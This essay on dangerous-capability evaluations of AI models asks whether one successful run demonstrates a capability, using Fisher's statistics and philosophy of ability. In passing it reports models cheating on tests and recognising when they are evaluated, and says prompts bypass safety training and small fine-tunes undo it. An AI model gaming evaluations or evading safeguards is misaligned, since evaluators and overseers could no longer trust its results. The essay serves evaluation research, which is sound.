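# When is a dangerous AI capability demonstrated? Fisher's reliable-procedure criterion and single evaluation runs

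## Dangerous-capability evaluations and what one run records

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Increasingly, evaluators test them as agents, using software that lets them run programs, read files and take many actions in a row without human intervention. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the usual subjects are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself.

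Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do or help someone do. Alignment research studies a separate question, whether the model behaves as its developers intended. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, adds that an impressive skill counts as dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone who has no centrifuges.

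For that reason, some biology evaluations involve people as well as models. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as nonexperts with only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people finished the multi-stage work. Cybersecurity evaluators can often leave out human participants, because the whole attack takes place on computers and a program can check whether it worked.

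Model developers, government bodies and independent groups such as the nonprofit METR all run such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, tests models before their release, but it has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

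The results of these evaluations can affect what precautions a company takes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that AI companies have published. These policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to facilitate the development of a biological weapon, and commit the company to test whether its models are getting close. If a model gets close, the company is supposed to tighten security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and put safeguards on its use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same kind of test is part of voluntary commitments to the White House and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It calls for better reporting of these tests, partly because governments can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

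### One run, from start to score

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task, from a fresh start to a scored end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one kind of run in detail. The institute gave nine models 71 "capture the flag" tasks, hacking exercises where the player has to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Each model had ten runs at each task, 6,390 in all.

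A run began when the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, sent the model a description of its role and task. The model worked inside an isolated Linux computer with five tools: one for Python code, a command line, two for taking compiled programs apart, and one for submitting a flag. Each message the model wrote could include hidden reasoning, commentary and a command for one of the tools. The scaffold executed the command, added the output to the conversation and sent it back to the model for its next message. If a message contained no command, the scaffold added a line telling the model to continue. The run ended when the model submitted the correct flag, exceeded its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

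The set-up consists of the model version, scaffold, prompt, tools and computing budget. A result applies to a particular set-up, because giving the same model a different scaffold or a bigger budget in effect changes the test.

Each run produces a transcript, which logs everything the model wrote and everything the tools returned. In the institute's study, most transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages. A grader then scores the run. Here the grader only had to compare the submitted string with the right one, but other tasks need a program that runs tests on code, a human expert, or a second language model with a marking scheme. Anthropic distinguishes between what a transcript contains and what actually happened. For example, an agent may end by reporting that it has booked a flight, and the grader should then check whether the database holds a reservation.

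Scores of this kind can mislead. One of the nine models, labelled B4 by the institute, spent about 30% of its runs writing variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually into the tool for submitting flags. The grader marked those runs as failures, but they don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks. B4 clearly needed more elicitation, which is evaluators' term for using prompts, tools, training or more computation to get a model's best performance. The tasks themselves can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. A model can also pass without having the capability being tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan describes models that cheat more than they used to and learn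 to recognise when they are being evaluated.

### Why the next run can come out differently

Even when the task is sound, the model cooperates and the grader is accurate, a second run of the same set-up on the same task may have the opposite result. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) covers 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others under identical conditions.

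The most direct cause is chance in the model's own writing. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The formula is

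p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is the "temperature", a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1 the agent looks up the customer's order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a clarifying question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. So more than a third of the time it does something other than the top-scoring option. At T = 0.5 the top option's probability rises to 0.869, and at T = 2 it drops to 0.453.

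Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always selects the top-scoring token, does not eliminate variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs, half of them at temperature zero, of coding agents on 500 software tasks. Outcomes at zero varied about as much as the rest. Computers round off as they add long lists of numbers, so the sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which two runs diverged was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at zero.

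Bjarnason and colleagues also show that a single token can change whether a run succeeds. The task was a small change to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model went on to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked inside a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it looked through the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

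Whatever the model writes becomes part of what it reads next, so an early difference between runs tends to grow, and it can grow further in a longer task. If a model gets each step of a 32-step task right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it finishes with probability 0.97³², about 38%. At 0.99 per step, the figure is 72%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can often go back and repair a mistake, but repairs use up budget. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one agent spent 50 steps on an unproductive approach to an unfamiliar part of the screen. A detour like that may leave too few steps to finish the task. On an expense-claim task in the same benchmark, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

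Results also depend on the machines used for the evaluation. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model with one scaffold on one set of tasks, and varied only the computing resources that each task could use. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the strictest one. Under the strict cap, the system killed a task's container (the walled-off space in which the agent's programs run) as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard packages, and under a tight cap they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Evaluators can hold a memory cap fixed as part of the set-up, but the load on shared servers is harder to control. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because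 the servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they had not measured the effect.

A given set-up therefore has a success rate, the probability that one run succeeds, on a given task. A single run is a poor guide to this rate, because success is likely if the rate is 90% but also happens one time in twenty if the rate is 5%.

### What a coin can teach

A coin can illustrate the terms statisticians use for results that depend on chance. Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin favours heads. Her null hypothesis is the exact hypothesis that the effect is absent, here that heads has a probability of one half. A significant result is one that would be rare, by a standard fixed beforehand, if the null hypothesis were true. Before tossing the coin ten times, she decides to count nine or ten heads as significant. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain nine or more heads, so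 a fair coin gives such a result about 1.1% of the time, and she may reject the null hypothesis if she sees it. Five heads would not prove that the coin is fair, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time also gives exactly five heads in ten tosses about one time in five.

Power is the probability that the test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is present. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, her ten tosses will produce nine or more heads only 38% of the time, so she will usually miss even a bias this large. If she tosses the coin 30 times and requires 22 or more heads, which a fair coin produces 0.8% of the time, her power rises to 87%.

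One toss can never be significant under a rule like the gambler's, since a fair coin comes up heads half the time. Her experiment consists of all ten tosses and the rule for reading them. Similarly, an AI evaluation consists of a planned set of runs and their scoring and analysis, and a single run corresponds roughly to one of her tosses. A single run is therefore less than one experiment in the sense used by the statistician R. A. Fisher. In 1935, Fisher held that even one experiment is not enough to demonstrate a phenomenon, which takes a procedure that rarely fails to give a significant result.

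A single successful hacking run is somewhat stronger evidence than a single coin toss landing heads, because nobody expects a program with no hacking skill to take over a company's network by luck. The UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs, and that a newer version later did so in 6 of 10. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten runs. NIST took that one run to indicate that Kimi K3 is capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own.

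If Kimi K3's success rate on this task is 10%, a fresh set of ten runs would contain no successes about 35% of the time, leaving the agency with no completed attack to cite for the same model. What can anyone justifiably claim about a model that has completed a dangerous task once?

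## Fisher's criterion: a procedure that rarely fails

Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics while analysing crop trials, addressed the general form of this question at least three times. Each time, his answer depended on whether the experimenter could repeat the result. In 1926 he wrote that a scientific fact is established only when a well-designed experiment "rarely fails to give this level of significance" (collected in *On Significance (-1949)*, 2024). He preferred the 5% level, meaning a result that chance alone would produce at most one time in twenty.

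Fisher (1929) made the point at more length in *The Statistical Method in Psychical Research*, written for the Society for Psychical Research, whose members investigated telepathy and similar claims. An investigator who believed every result significant at the 5% level would be fooled by about one in twenty of his tests of effects that don't exist. Fisher argued that a sensible investigator uses the test only to ignore experiments without a significant result. He claims that a phenomenon is demonstrable only once he knows how to design an experiment that will rarely fail to show it. Until then, he leaves isolated results that he can't reproduce "in suspense pending further investigation".

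A result in suspense is still a reason to do another experiment. Giles (2011), in *Are you in need of some psychic help*, describes Fisher's usual practice. If chance would produce the result less than 1% of the time, Fisher declared that the effect had been shown. If the figure was above 20%, he concluded that any effect was too small for that experiment to detect. Between those figures, he planned the next experiment carefully. If that account is right, Fisher was sometimes less strict in practice than in his published work.

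### Eight cups of tea

The best-known version of the criterion is in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), in a chapter later reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A lady says she can tell by taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and serves them in random order. She knows there are four of each kind and has to sort the cups into two groups of four.

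If she has no such ability, she is guessing among all the ways to pick four cups out of eight. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups one after another. Each set of four can be picked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 sets, and only one of them is right. Under the null hypothesis, that the order of pouring doesn't affect her judgments, the probability of a perfect score is therefore 1/70, or about 1.4%, which is well below 5%.

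One mistake in each group would make the result too likely by luck to meet Fisher's standard. She could get three right and one wrong in each group in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, and Fisher added the one perfect sorting because any fair standard that accepts a result must also accept a better one. Guessing would therefore do at least this well in 17 of 70 cases, or 24%. An experiment with only six cups would be useless at his standard, since even a perfect score would come up by luck one time in twenty.

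The figure of 1/70 is correct only if the experimenter prepares the cups properly. Suppose he put sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others. A lady who couldn't taste the order of pouring could still separate the sweet cups from the rest, and by guessing which group was milk-first she would get a perfect score half the time. The experimenter has to avoid mistakes like this. He can't eliminate smaller differences, such as the thickness of the china or the temperature of the tea, so he assigns the cups at random. Even if those differences completely determine which four cups she picks as milk-first, a random draw will match her choice one time in 70. A hacking exercise with the flag left in a readable file has the same fault as the sugared tea, because a model with no hacking skill can pass it.

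Suppose the lady sorts all eight cups correctly. The result is significant, but Fisher wrote that "no isolated experiment, however significant in itself, can suffice" to demonstrate a natural phenomenon, because rare coincidences do happen, as often as their probability implies. He argued that an experimenter needs "a reliable method of procedure", and that a phenomenon is demonstrable when "we know how to conduct an experiment" that will "rarely fail" to produce a significant result.

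If 70 people who are only guessing each take the test once, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. That score looks the same as one from someone who can taste the difference. If the experimenter tests both people again, the guesser has a one in 70 chance of another perfect score.

### Eight failures in ten sessions

The lady might object that the test is too harsh, because she claimed only to be right more often than not and a single mistake makes her fail. Fisher thought this objection was reasonable and offered two remedies. One is a bigger experiment. With twelve cups, six of each kind, there are 924 possible sortings, of which 37 (4%) have at most one mistake in each group, so she can make that many mistakes and still get a significant result.

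The other remedy is to repeat the original experiment, say, ten times and count the perfect sessions. If she is guessing, the probability of at least one perfect session is 1 − (69/70)¹⁰, about 0.134, so one in ten is unconvincing. The probability of exactly one is 10 × (1/70) × (69/70)⁹, about 0.126, which leaves about 0.0085 for two or more. Two perfect sessions would therefore be significant, and Fisher was willing to say that they demonstrated her ability despite her mistakes in the other eight.

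He added that the calculation is invalid if the experimenter leaves out the failed sessions. The chance of getting two perfect sessions out of two by luck is 1 in 4,900. The chance of getting two or more out of ten is about 1 in 118. If the lady had sat the test 100 times, she would get at least two perfect sessions by luck 42% of the time. A reader who sees only the two successes can't tell these cases apart, and the same problem arises when AI evaluators don't report their failed runs.

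### A reliable procedure for an unreliable subject

No published work appears to apply Fisher's criterion by name to claims about dangerous AI capabilities, so the argument below is by analogy. A run corresponds to one of the lady's sessions, and an evaluation to the whole series.

The lady's ten sessions show that the word "reliable" applies to the experimenter's procedure. The subject can be quite unreliable. Take a model that succeeds in 30% of its runs at some task, and suppose that a model without the relevant skill would pass 1% of the time. Most people would call a tool that fails 70% of the time unreliable. But an evaluator can decide beforehand to do 20 runs and to count two or more successes as significant. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least two successes in n runs is

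P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.01 and n = 20, the unskilled model passes only 1.7% of the time. With p = 0.3, the pass rate is 99%, so the procedure almost always detects a model that fails on most runs. With ten runs, the rate drops to 85%, and the evaluation would miss the same model about one time in seven.

| Runs | Successes needed | Significant result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
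|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 26% | 85% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 61% | 99% |
| 60 | 3 | 2.2% | 95% | over 99.9% |

In the top row, a single success is significant because an unskilled model would succeed only one time in a hundred. A single run still does not meet Fisher's criterion, because an evaluator who relied on it would fail to get a significant result from the 30% model seven times out of ten.

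Fisher's criterion has two parts. A success should rarely happen by chance, and the experiment should rarely fail to produce one. The first part is easy to meet for some tasks. A chance rate of 1% may suit a task that a model could pass with a lucky guess, but for the 32-step network attack, one genuine success is enough to rule out chance. The second part still has to be met. NIST saw Kimi K3 complete the attack in one of ten runs. If the true success rate is 10%, it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

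These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the success rate stays the same. If 20 runs take place on the same afternoon and a slow server affects them all, they provide less evidence than 20 independent runs would.

### Three readings of "reliable method of procedure"

Fisher never said how often "rarely" was, or who had to do the repeating. His words fit at least three different requirements.

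Fisher's criterion could require replication, meaning that experimenters actually repeat the work and get significant results again. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors read Fisher this way in a passage that the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes and discusses in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, a chapter of her book on statistical inference (Mayo 2018). On their reading, one experiment can't establish a cause, which takes more significant results from other laboratories or under other conditions. An example in Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* shows why this might matter. Charles Darwin had grown 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The crossed plants were taller by 2.6 inches on average. Fisher divided this difference by its standard error, a measure of how much such an average varies by chance, and got 2.148,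 when significance at the 5% level required 2.145. By itself, this result is barely significant. But Darwin had asked his cousin Francis Galton to examine seven kinds of plant, and in five of them Galton found much the same ratio between the heights of the crossed and self-fertilised plants. Darwin wrote that measurements of a few pairs were worth little unless larger experiments on other species confirmed them.

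On another reading, Fisher wanted high power. Power is a property of an experiment's design, so an evaluator can calculate it before any runs, as in the table. But the evaluator has to assume a success rate to do so, and after seeing one success in one run, they have very little idea what rate to assume.

Fisher's phrase "know how" suggests a third requirement, a recipe. He used the phrase in 1935, and in 1929 he treated as undecided the results that an investigator "does not know how to reproduce". For a model, the recipe is the full set-up, written down well enough for someone else to use.

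An evaluation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. An evaluation of 20 runs with six successes probably has high power at the model's true success rate, even if nobody has repeated it. Two teams might each see a model succeed without either keeping the prompt that worked, so the result has in a sense been replicated, but there is no recipe. If a recipe works only 30% of the time, the evaluator needs more runs to make the whole procedure reliable.

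The know-how reading seems to fit Fisher's wording best. He called a phenomenon "demonstrable", which describes what an experimenter can do, and he might have written "demonstrated" if he had only wanted to count past successes. Under this reading, power measures how good the procedure is, and replication is evidence that it works for other people. An evaluator who has one success should therefore try to find out what produced it and whether the same set-up will produce it again.

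### Power, and Fisher's quarrel with it

Fisher would have disliked having his criterion explained in terms of power. The concept came from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose 1933 theory of testing recognises two kinds of error. The first is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the second is failing to reject a false one. Power is the probability of avoiding the second kind of error.

In the 1956 reprint of the tea chapter, Fisher maintained that errors of the second kind have no meaning for simple tests of significance, because the null hypothesis specifies only what to expect if it is true. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he also attacked the idea that significance tests are a way of making decisions. He suggested that mathematicians "without personal contact with the Natural Sciences" had often been misled and had confused scientific inference with acceptance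 sampling, where a buyer inspects part of a batch of goods to decide whether to take all of it.

Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agreed that nobody could calculate such errors from the null hypothesis alone. He concluded that an experimenter should also state the alternatives, which he thought most scientists had in mind anyway. His example of what happens otherwise came from Fisher's own field. In 1930, Fisher and a colleague, John Wishart, had tested whether nitrogen and phosphate fertilisers affected each other's action on crops, found nothing significant, and then presented their results as if there were no such interaction. Neyman had shown in 1935 that trials of this kind, with only three repeats of each treatment, could miss real interactions far more often than a farmer might expect from the 5% level. Neyman (1957) added that the importance of a miss depends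 on how far the null hypothesis is from the truth. Overlooking a model that succeeds 2% of the time where chance gives 1% is usually less serious than overlooking one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Neyman was right on the narrow point, and Fisher's own criterion shows it. Whether an experiment will "rarely fail" depends on what happens when the phenomenon is real, which the null hypothesis doesn't describe. Fisher did recognise that larger experiments were more "sensitive" and could detect a weaker ability in the lady, but he declined to quantify this. An experimenter can also meet his criterion without assuming an alternative, by repeating the whole experiment many times and counting how often it gives a significant result. That could take decades with crops, but with a model it takes computing time, and an evaluator can use exactly the same weights each time.

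### Reproducible effects and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories, faced a similar problem. A theory about probabilities is hard to refute because it doesn't strictly rule anything out. Even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. In a 1959 passage that Mayo quotes, Popper answered that extremely improbable events may occur, but they are not physical effects, because they are "not reproducible at will". If experimenters find a deviation from the theory that they can reproduce, he argued, they should take the theory as refuted. Mayo believes that Popper based this rule on Fisher, although Popper seldom cited him.

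One of her examples is kuru, a fatal brain disease that was widespread among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes. Stanley Prusiner's preparations of the agent behind this family of diseases contained protein and no nucleic acid, and at first he thought he had made a mistake. But he kept getting the same result. The agent stayed infectious after treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria, while substances that destroy proteins disabled it, and researchers eventually passed the disease to animals in experiments. Biologists gave up the old rule once they could produce on purpose what had first been an odd result in one laboratory.

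Popper had in mind events so improbable that nobody could expect to see them again. But if a model succeeds in one run out of ten, an evaluator with a budget for a few dozen runs can expect to see another success, so by Popper's standard it is a valid effect, though an intermittent one.

On Mayo's own account, which she calls severe testing, data support a claim only if the claim fits the data and, had it been false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit. Suppose a model succeeds in six runs out of 20. The claim that its success rate is above 1% has passed a severe test, because a model with a 1% rate would do that well about once in 30 million evaluations. The claim that its rate is at least 30% has not, because a model with a 20% rate would get six or more successes about one time in five. If the task was a practice exercise with no defenders, the claim that the model could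 break into a well-guarded bank has hardly been tested.

Severity mainly protects against believing something false too easily, while Fisher's "rarely fail" concerns whether the experimenter can produce the effect when it is there. Mayo wants both, and she lists inferring a genuine effect from one isolated significant result as a fallacy. She would treat such a result as an indication and perhaps as a reason to collect more data.

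### Objections to significance testing

Significance tests have been criticised for decades, and some of the criticisms also apply to Fisher's criterion. The most damaging is that a procedure can have a low failure rate because of bad research practices. A researcher who is free to drop awkward subjects, or to switch to whichever measurement looks best, can get a significant result from pure noise nearly every time. The committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had invented data, also criticised a wider research culture, and it listed repeating an experiment until it works as one of the violations.

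The reply is that such results were never significant, because the stated probability of 5% is wrong. Fisher's rule about the failed sessions already covers part of this, and Mayo's requirement that a false claim should usually do badly on the test covers the rest. This matters for evaluators because elicitation largely consists of trying things until something works. That's a fine way to find a good prompt, but the runs used to choose the prompt can't also test it, so a fair test needs fresh runs.

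The psychologist Paul Meehl complained that his colleagues treated the rejection of a null hypothesis as support for whatever theory they favoured. He pointed out that with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. After reading Meehl, the philosopher Imre Lakatos wondered whether statistical techniques in the social sciences mainly served to produce "phoney corroborations". Mayo replies, fairly, that Meehl was describing a misuse, since Fisher never allowed the step from a statistical effect to a theory about its cause. But Meehl's point about trivial differences still applies to Fisher's criterion. With 10,000 runs, an evaluator would almost always get a significant result from a model that succeeds 1.5% of the time when chance gives 1%. The procedure would rarely fail, so it would meet the criterion even though the effect is tiny. A claim that a capability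 is demonstrated should therefore include an estimate of the success rate.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, made a more philosophical objection in 1939. A significance test adds up the probability of the actual result and of all the more extreme ones, so it may reject a true hypothesis because that hypothesis "has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". If someone gets three cups right out of four in each group, then on Jeffreys's view the probability of getting all four right shouldn't matter. Fisher's answer was to imagine the numbers reversed, with one chance in 70 of three right and 16 chances in 70 of four right. Three right would then be rare, but it would be absurd to be impressed by it when guessers often did better. Whether or not that answer succeeds, the objection concerns how to weigh data that an experimenter already has. How often a procedure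 will work is a question about results that haven't occurred yet, so anyone who asks it has to consider them.

Psychology has since, in effect, tested Fisher's warning. Between 2011 and 2015, the Reproducibility Project repeated studies from 100 articles that leading journals had published in 2008. Only about a third of the findings held up, depending on the definition, although the new studies had high power to detect effects as large as those in the originals. This supports the view that isolated significant results should be left in suspense. Failed replications are also hard to interpret, because some of the original researchers could say that the new team had missed a subtlety of the method. If they were right, their published descriptions weren't yet complete enough for others to follow. An AI evaluator who can't reproduce another team's success may likewise be told that they missed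 a detail of the scaffold or the prompt.

The last difficulty is that Fisher's criterion is a standard for saying that science has demonstrated something, and isn't a guide to action. In a later edition of *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher objected to people who spoke of significance tests as "Rules of Action", and he blamed much confusion on attempts to force the tests into a logical framework they weren't developed for. A person who has to act before the next experiment may have good reason to take a result in suspense seriously.

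## What it means for a model to have a capability

The philosopher Anthony Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life. Kenny thought this man lacks the ability to hit the bull's-eye because he couldn't do it again. If Kenny is right, reliability is part of what it means to be able to do something. A model that completes a network attack in one run out of ten might then lack the capability, even if everyone accepts that the successful run was genuine. Alternatively, reliability might be only evidence of a capability. Repeated successes would then help to rule out luck or a faulty test, but a model could have the capability and still fail most of the time.

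### General and specific abilities

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how and has often done it, but lacks the specific ability to serve there and then. A general ability has to work in many situations. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who claims that she can type sixty words a minute, by which she means more than that she once did it by a fluke.

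Mandelkern (2024) argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that a single success does establish a specific ability. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bull's-eye about once in 1,000 throws, always by luck. He puts the chance that she will be able to hit it with her throw at three o'clock at 0.1%, which matches his informal polling. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, since everyone knows that Susie has none. Because people might just be giving the chance that she *will* hit it, Mandelkern adds a basketball player who makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of coming off the bench to take one. The chance that she will score is 2%, but the chance that she can score still seems to be 10%.

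According to *Adaptive abilities* (2023), most philosophers who write about abilities are interested in a robust notion that includes reliable and controlled success. Alfred Mele allows for both this notion and a weaker one. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had what he calls the "simple" ability to do so, but not the "intentional" ability, which requires control.

This dispute matters less to AI evaluators than it might seem, because claims about dangerous capabilities are usually general and Mandelkern agrees that one hit doesn't show a general ability. For example, NIST took Kimi K3's one completed attack as a sign that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, which is a claim about other occasions and other networks.

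### Why one query is not enough

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply this literature to language models. They begin with a naive protocol. The evaluator decides what would count as performing the task and writes one query, which is a single instance of it. She fixes the background conditions, such as the prompt and the token sampling method, and gives the query to the model. If the model succeeds, she concludes that it has the capability. Otherwise, she concludes that it doesn't.

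They compare this to testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries by showing him a single vase. Kevin could get it right by guessing. Their more extreme example is UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any text, including a working cyberattack. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10⁴⁷, which isn't zero. If "can" meant only that success was possible, UNIFORM could do everything a language model can do by writing text.

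The first condition Harding and Sharadin place on an account of capabilities is reliability. They write that the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability. But they also write that possessing a capability requires more or less reliable performance, which makes reliability part of the concept as well as evidence for it.

Reliability here means reliability across different queries, such as a range of vases, which differs from reliability across repeated runs of one task. Suppose there are 100 hacking tasks. One model always solves the same task and never the others. A second model solves each task in 1% of its runs. Both have an average success rate of 1%, but only the first reliably solves any task, though the second might solve any of them given enough runs.

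An account of capability must also distinguish competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when someone dims the lights. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, although its weights haven't changed. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one, and they count the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold as background conditions. On their account, then, a capability belongs to the model itself, even though the model's success rate depends on the set-up.

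The remaining condition is non-coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the correct answer without adding anything. Coincidences like this can be perfectly reliable, so success in every run would not expose them. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised the whole collection, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of BERT, an early language model, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

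### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would do it when she tried. On their version, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of queries whenever it "tries" to do X. A model "tries" to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

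They propose a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't. For example, suppose the question is "What is 23 + 34?" If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will change its answer. If she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", it will still answer 57. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first part, because it gives the same answer for 24 + 34. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to say 57, but it fails the second part, because its answer can change when only the wording does. The test doesn't require a correct answer, so a model can count as trying to add even if it gets the sum wrong.

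An evaluator could use the same method on a hacking exercise. If she changes the hidden flag and the model submits the old one, it was probably reproducing a solution from its training data.

In the full protocol, the evaluator writes many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. She discards every output that wasn't an attempt, using a test she registered beforehand. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions.

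Models sometimes refuse a task, as B4 did in about 30% of its runs for the UK AI Security Institute. Discarding such non-attempts can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 runs. If it refused the task in the other 99, it succeeded every time it tried. If it tried and failed in the other 99, it isn't reliable under those conditions, and the evaluator would have to look for better ones. The model that refused could still be dangerous, because someone may find a prompt that stops it refusing. Still, one attempt is very little evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about a model that "tries" on only a narrow range of queries.

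The behavioural test has limits, some of which they point out. In a very specific task, any change to the input may matter. Two different activities may also produce exactly the same outputs, and researchers would then have to examine the computation inside the model to tell them apart. The test also seems to assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. When a model samples its tokens at random, its answer may change even though nothing relevant has. The evaluator would need several runs of each version of the query to distinguish random changes from those caused by the query, so she may need repeated runs even to find out whether one success was an attempt.

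Defining ability in terms of trying also faces a well-known objection. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, which remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model could be in a similar position if its developers trained it so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. Such a model would seem to have lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest a more complicated definition could handle this case.

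The case is hypothetical, because clever prompts bypass the usual safety training and a little further training undoes it. They therefore think such training mostly changes how often a model attempts a task and leaves its underlying capabilities intact. Similarly, they argue that a perfect content filter would stop a product from giving harmful answers, but the model behind it would keep the capability, and a thief who stole the weights would have the model without the filter.

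### How reliable is reliable enough?

Harding and Sharadin never give a number for "reliably". In a footnote, they write that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model exercises them in any situation. Jaster defends a similar view of human abilities. She argues that an agent can do something if they succeed in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it, and that the context determines what proportion is enough. When people compare two pianists, for example, they sometimes care only about each one's best performance.

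The footnote is plausible for hate speech, where a single output can do harm. But the threshold can't be zero, because UNIFORM would eventually write hate speech too. And if the threshold depends on the stakes, two evaluators could agree about every run and still disagree about whether the model has the capability, only because one is more worried about the harm. It would be clearer to report the success rate and argue separately about what rate is worrying.

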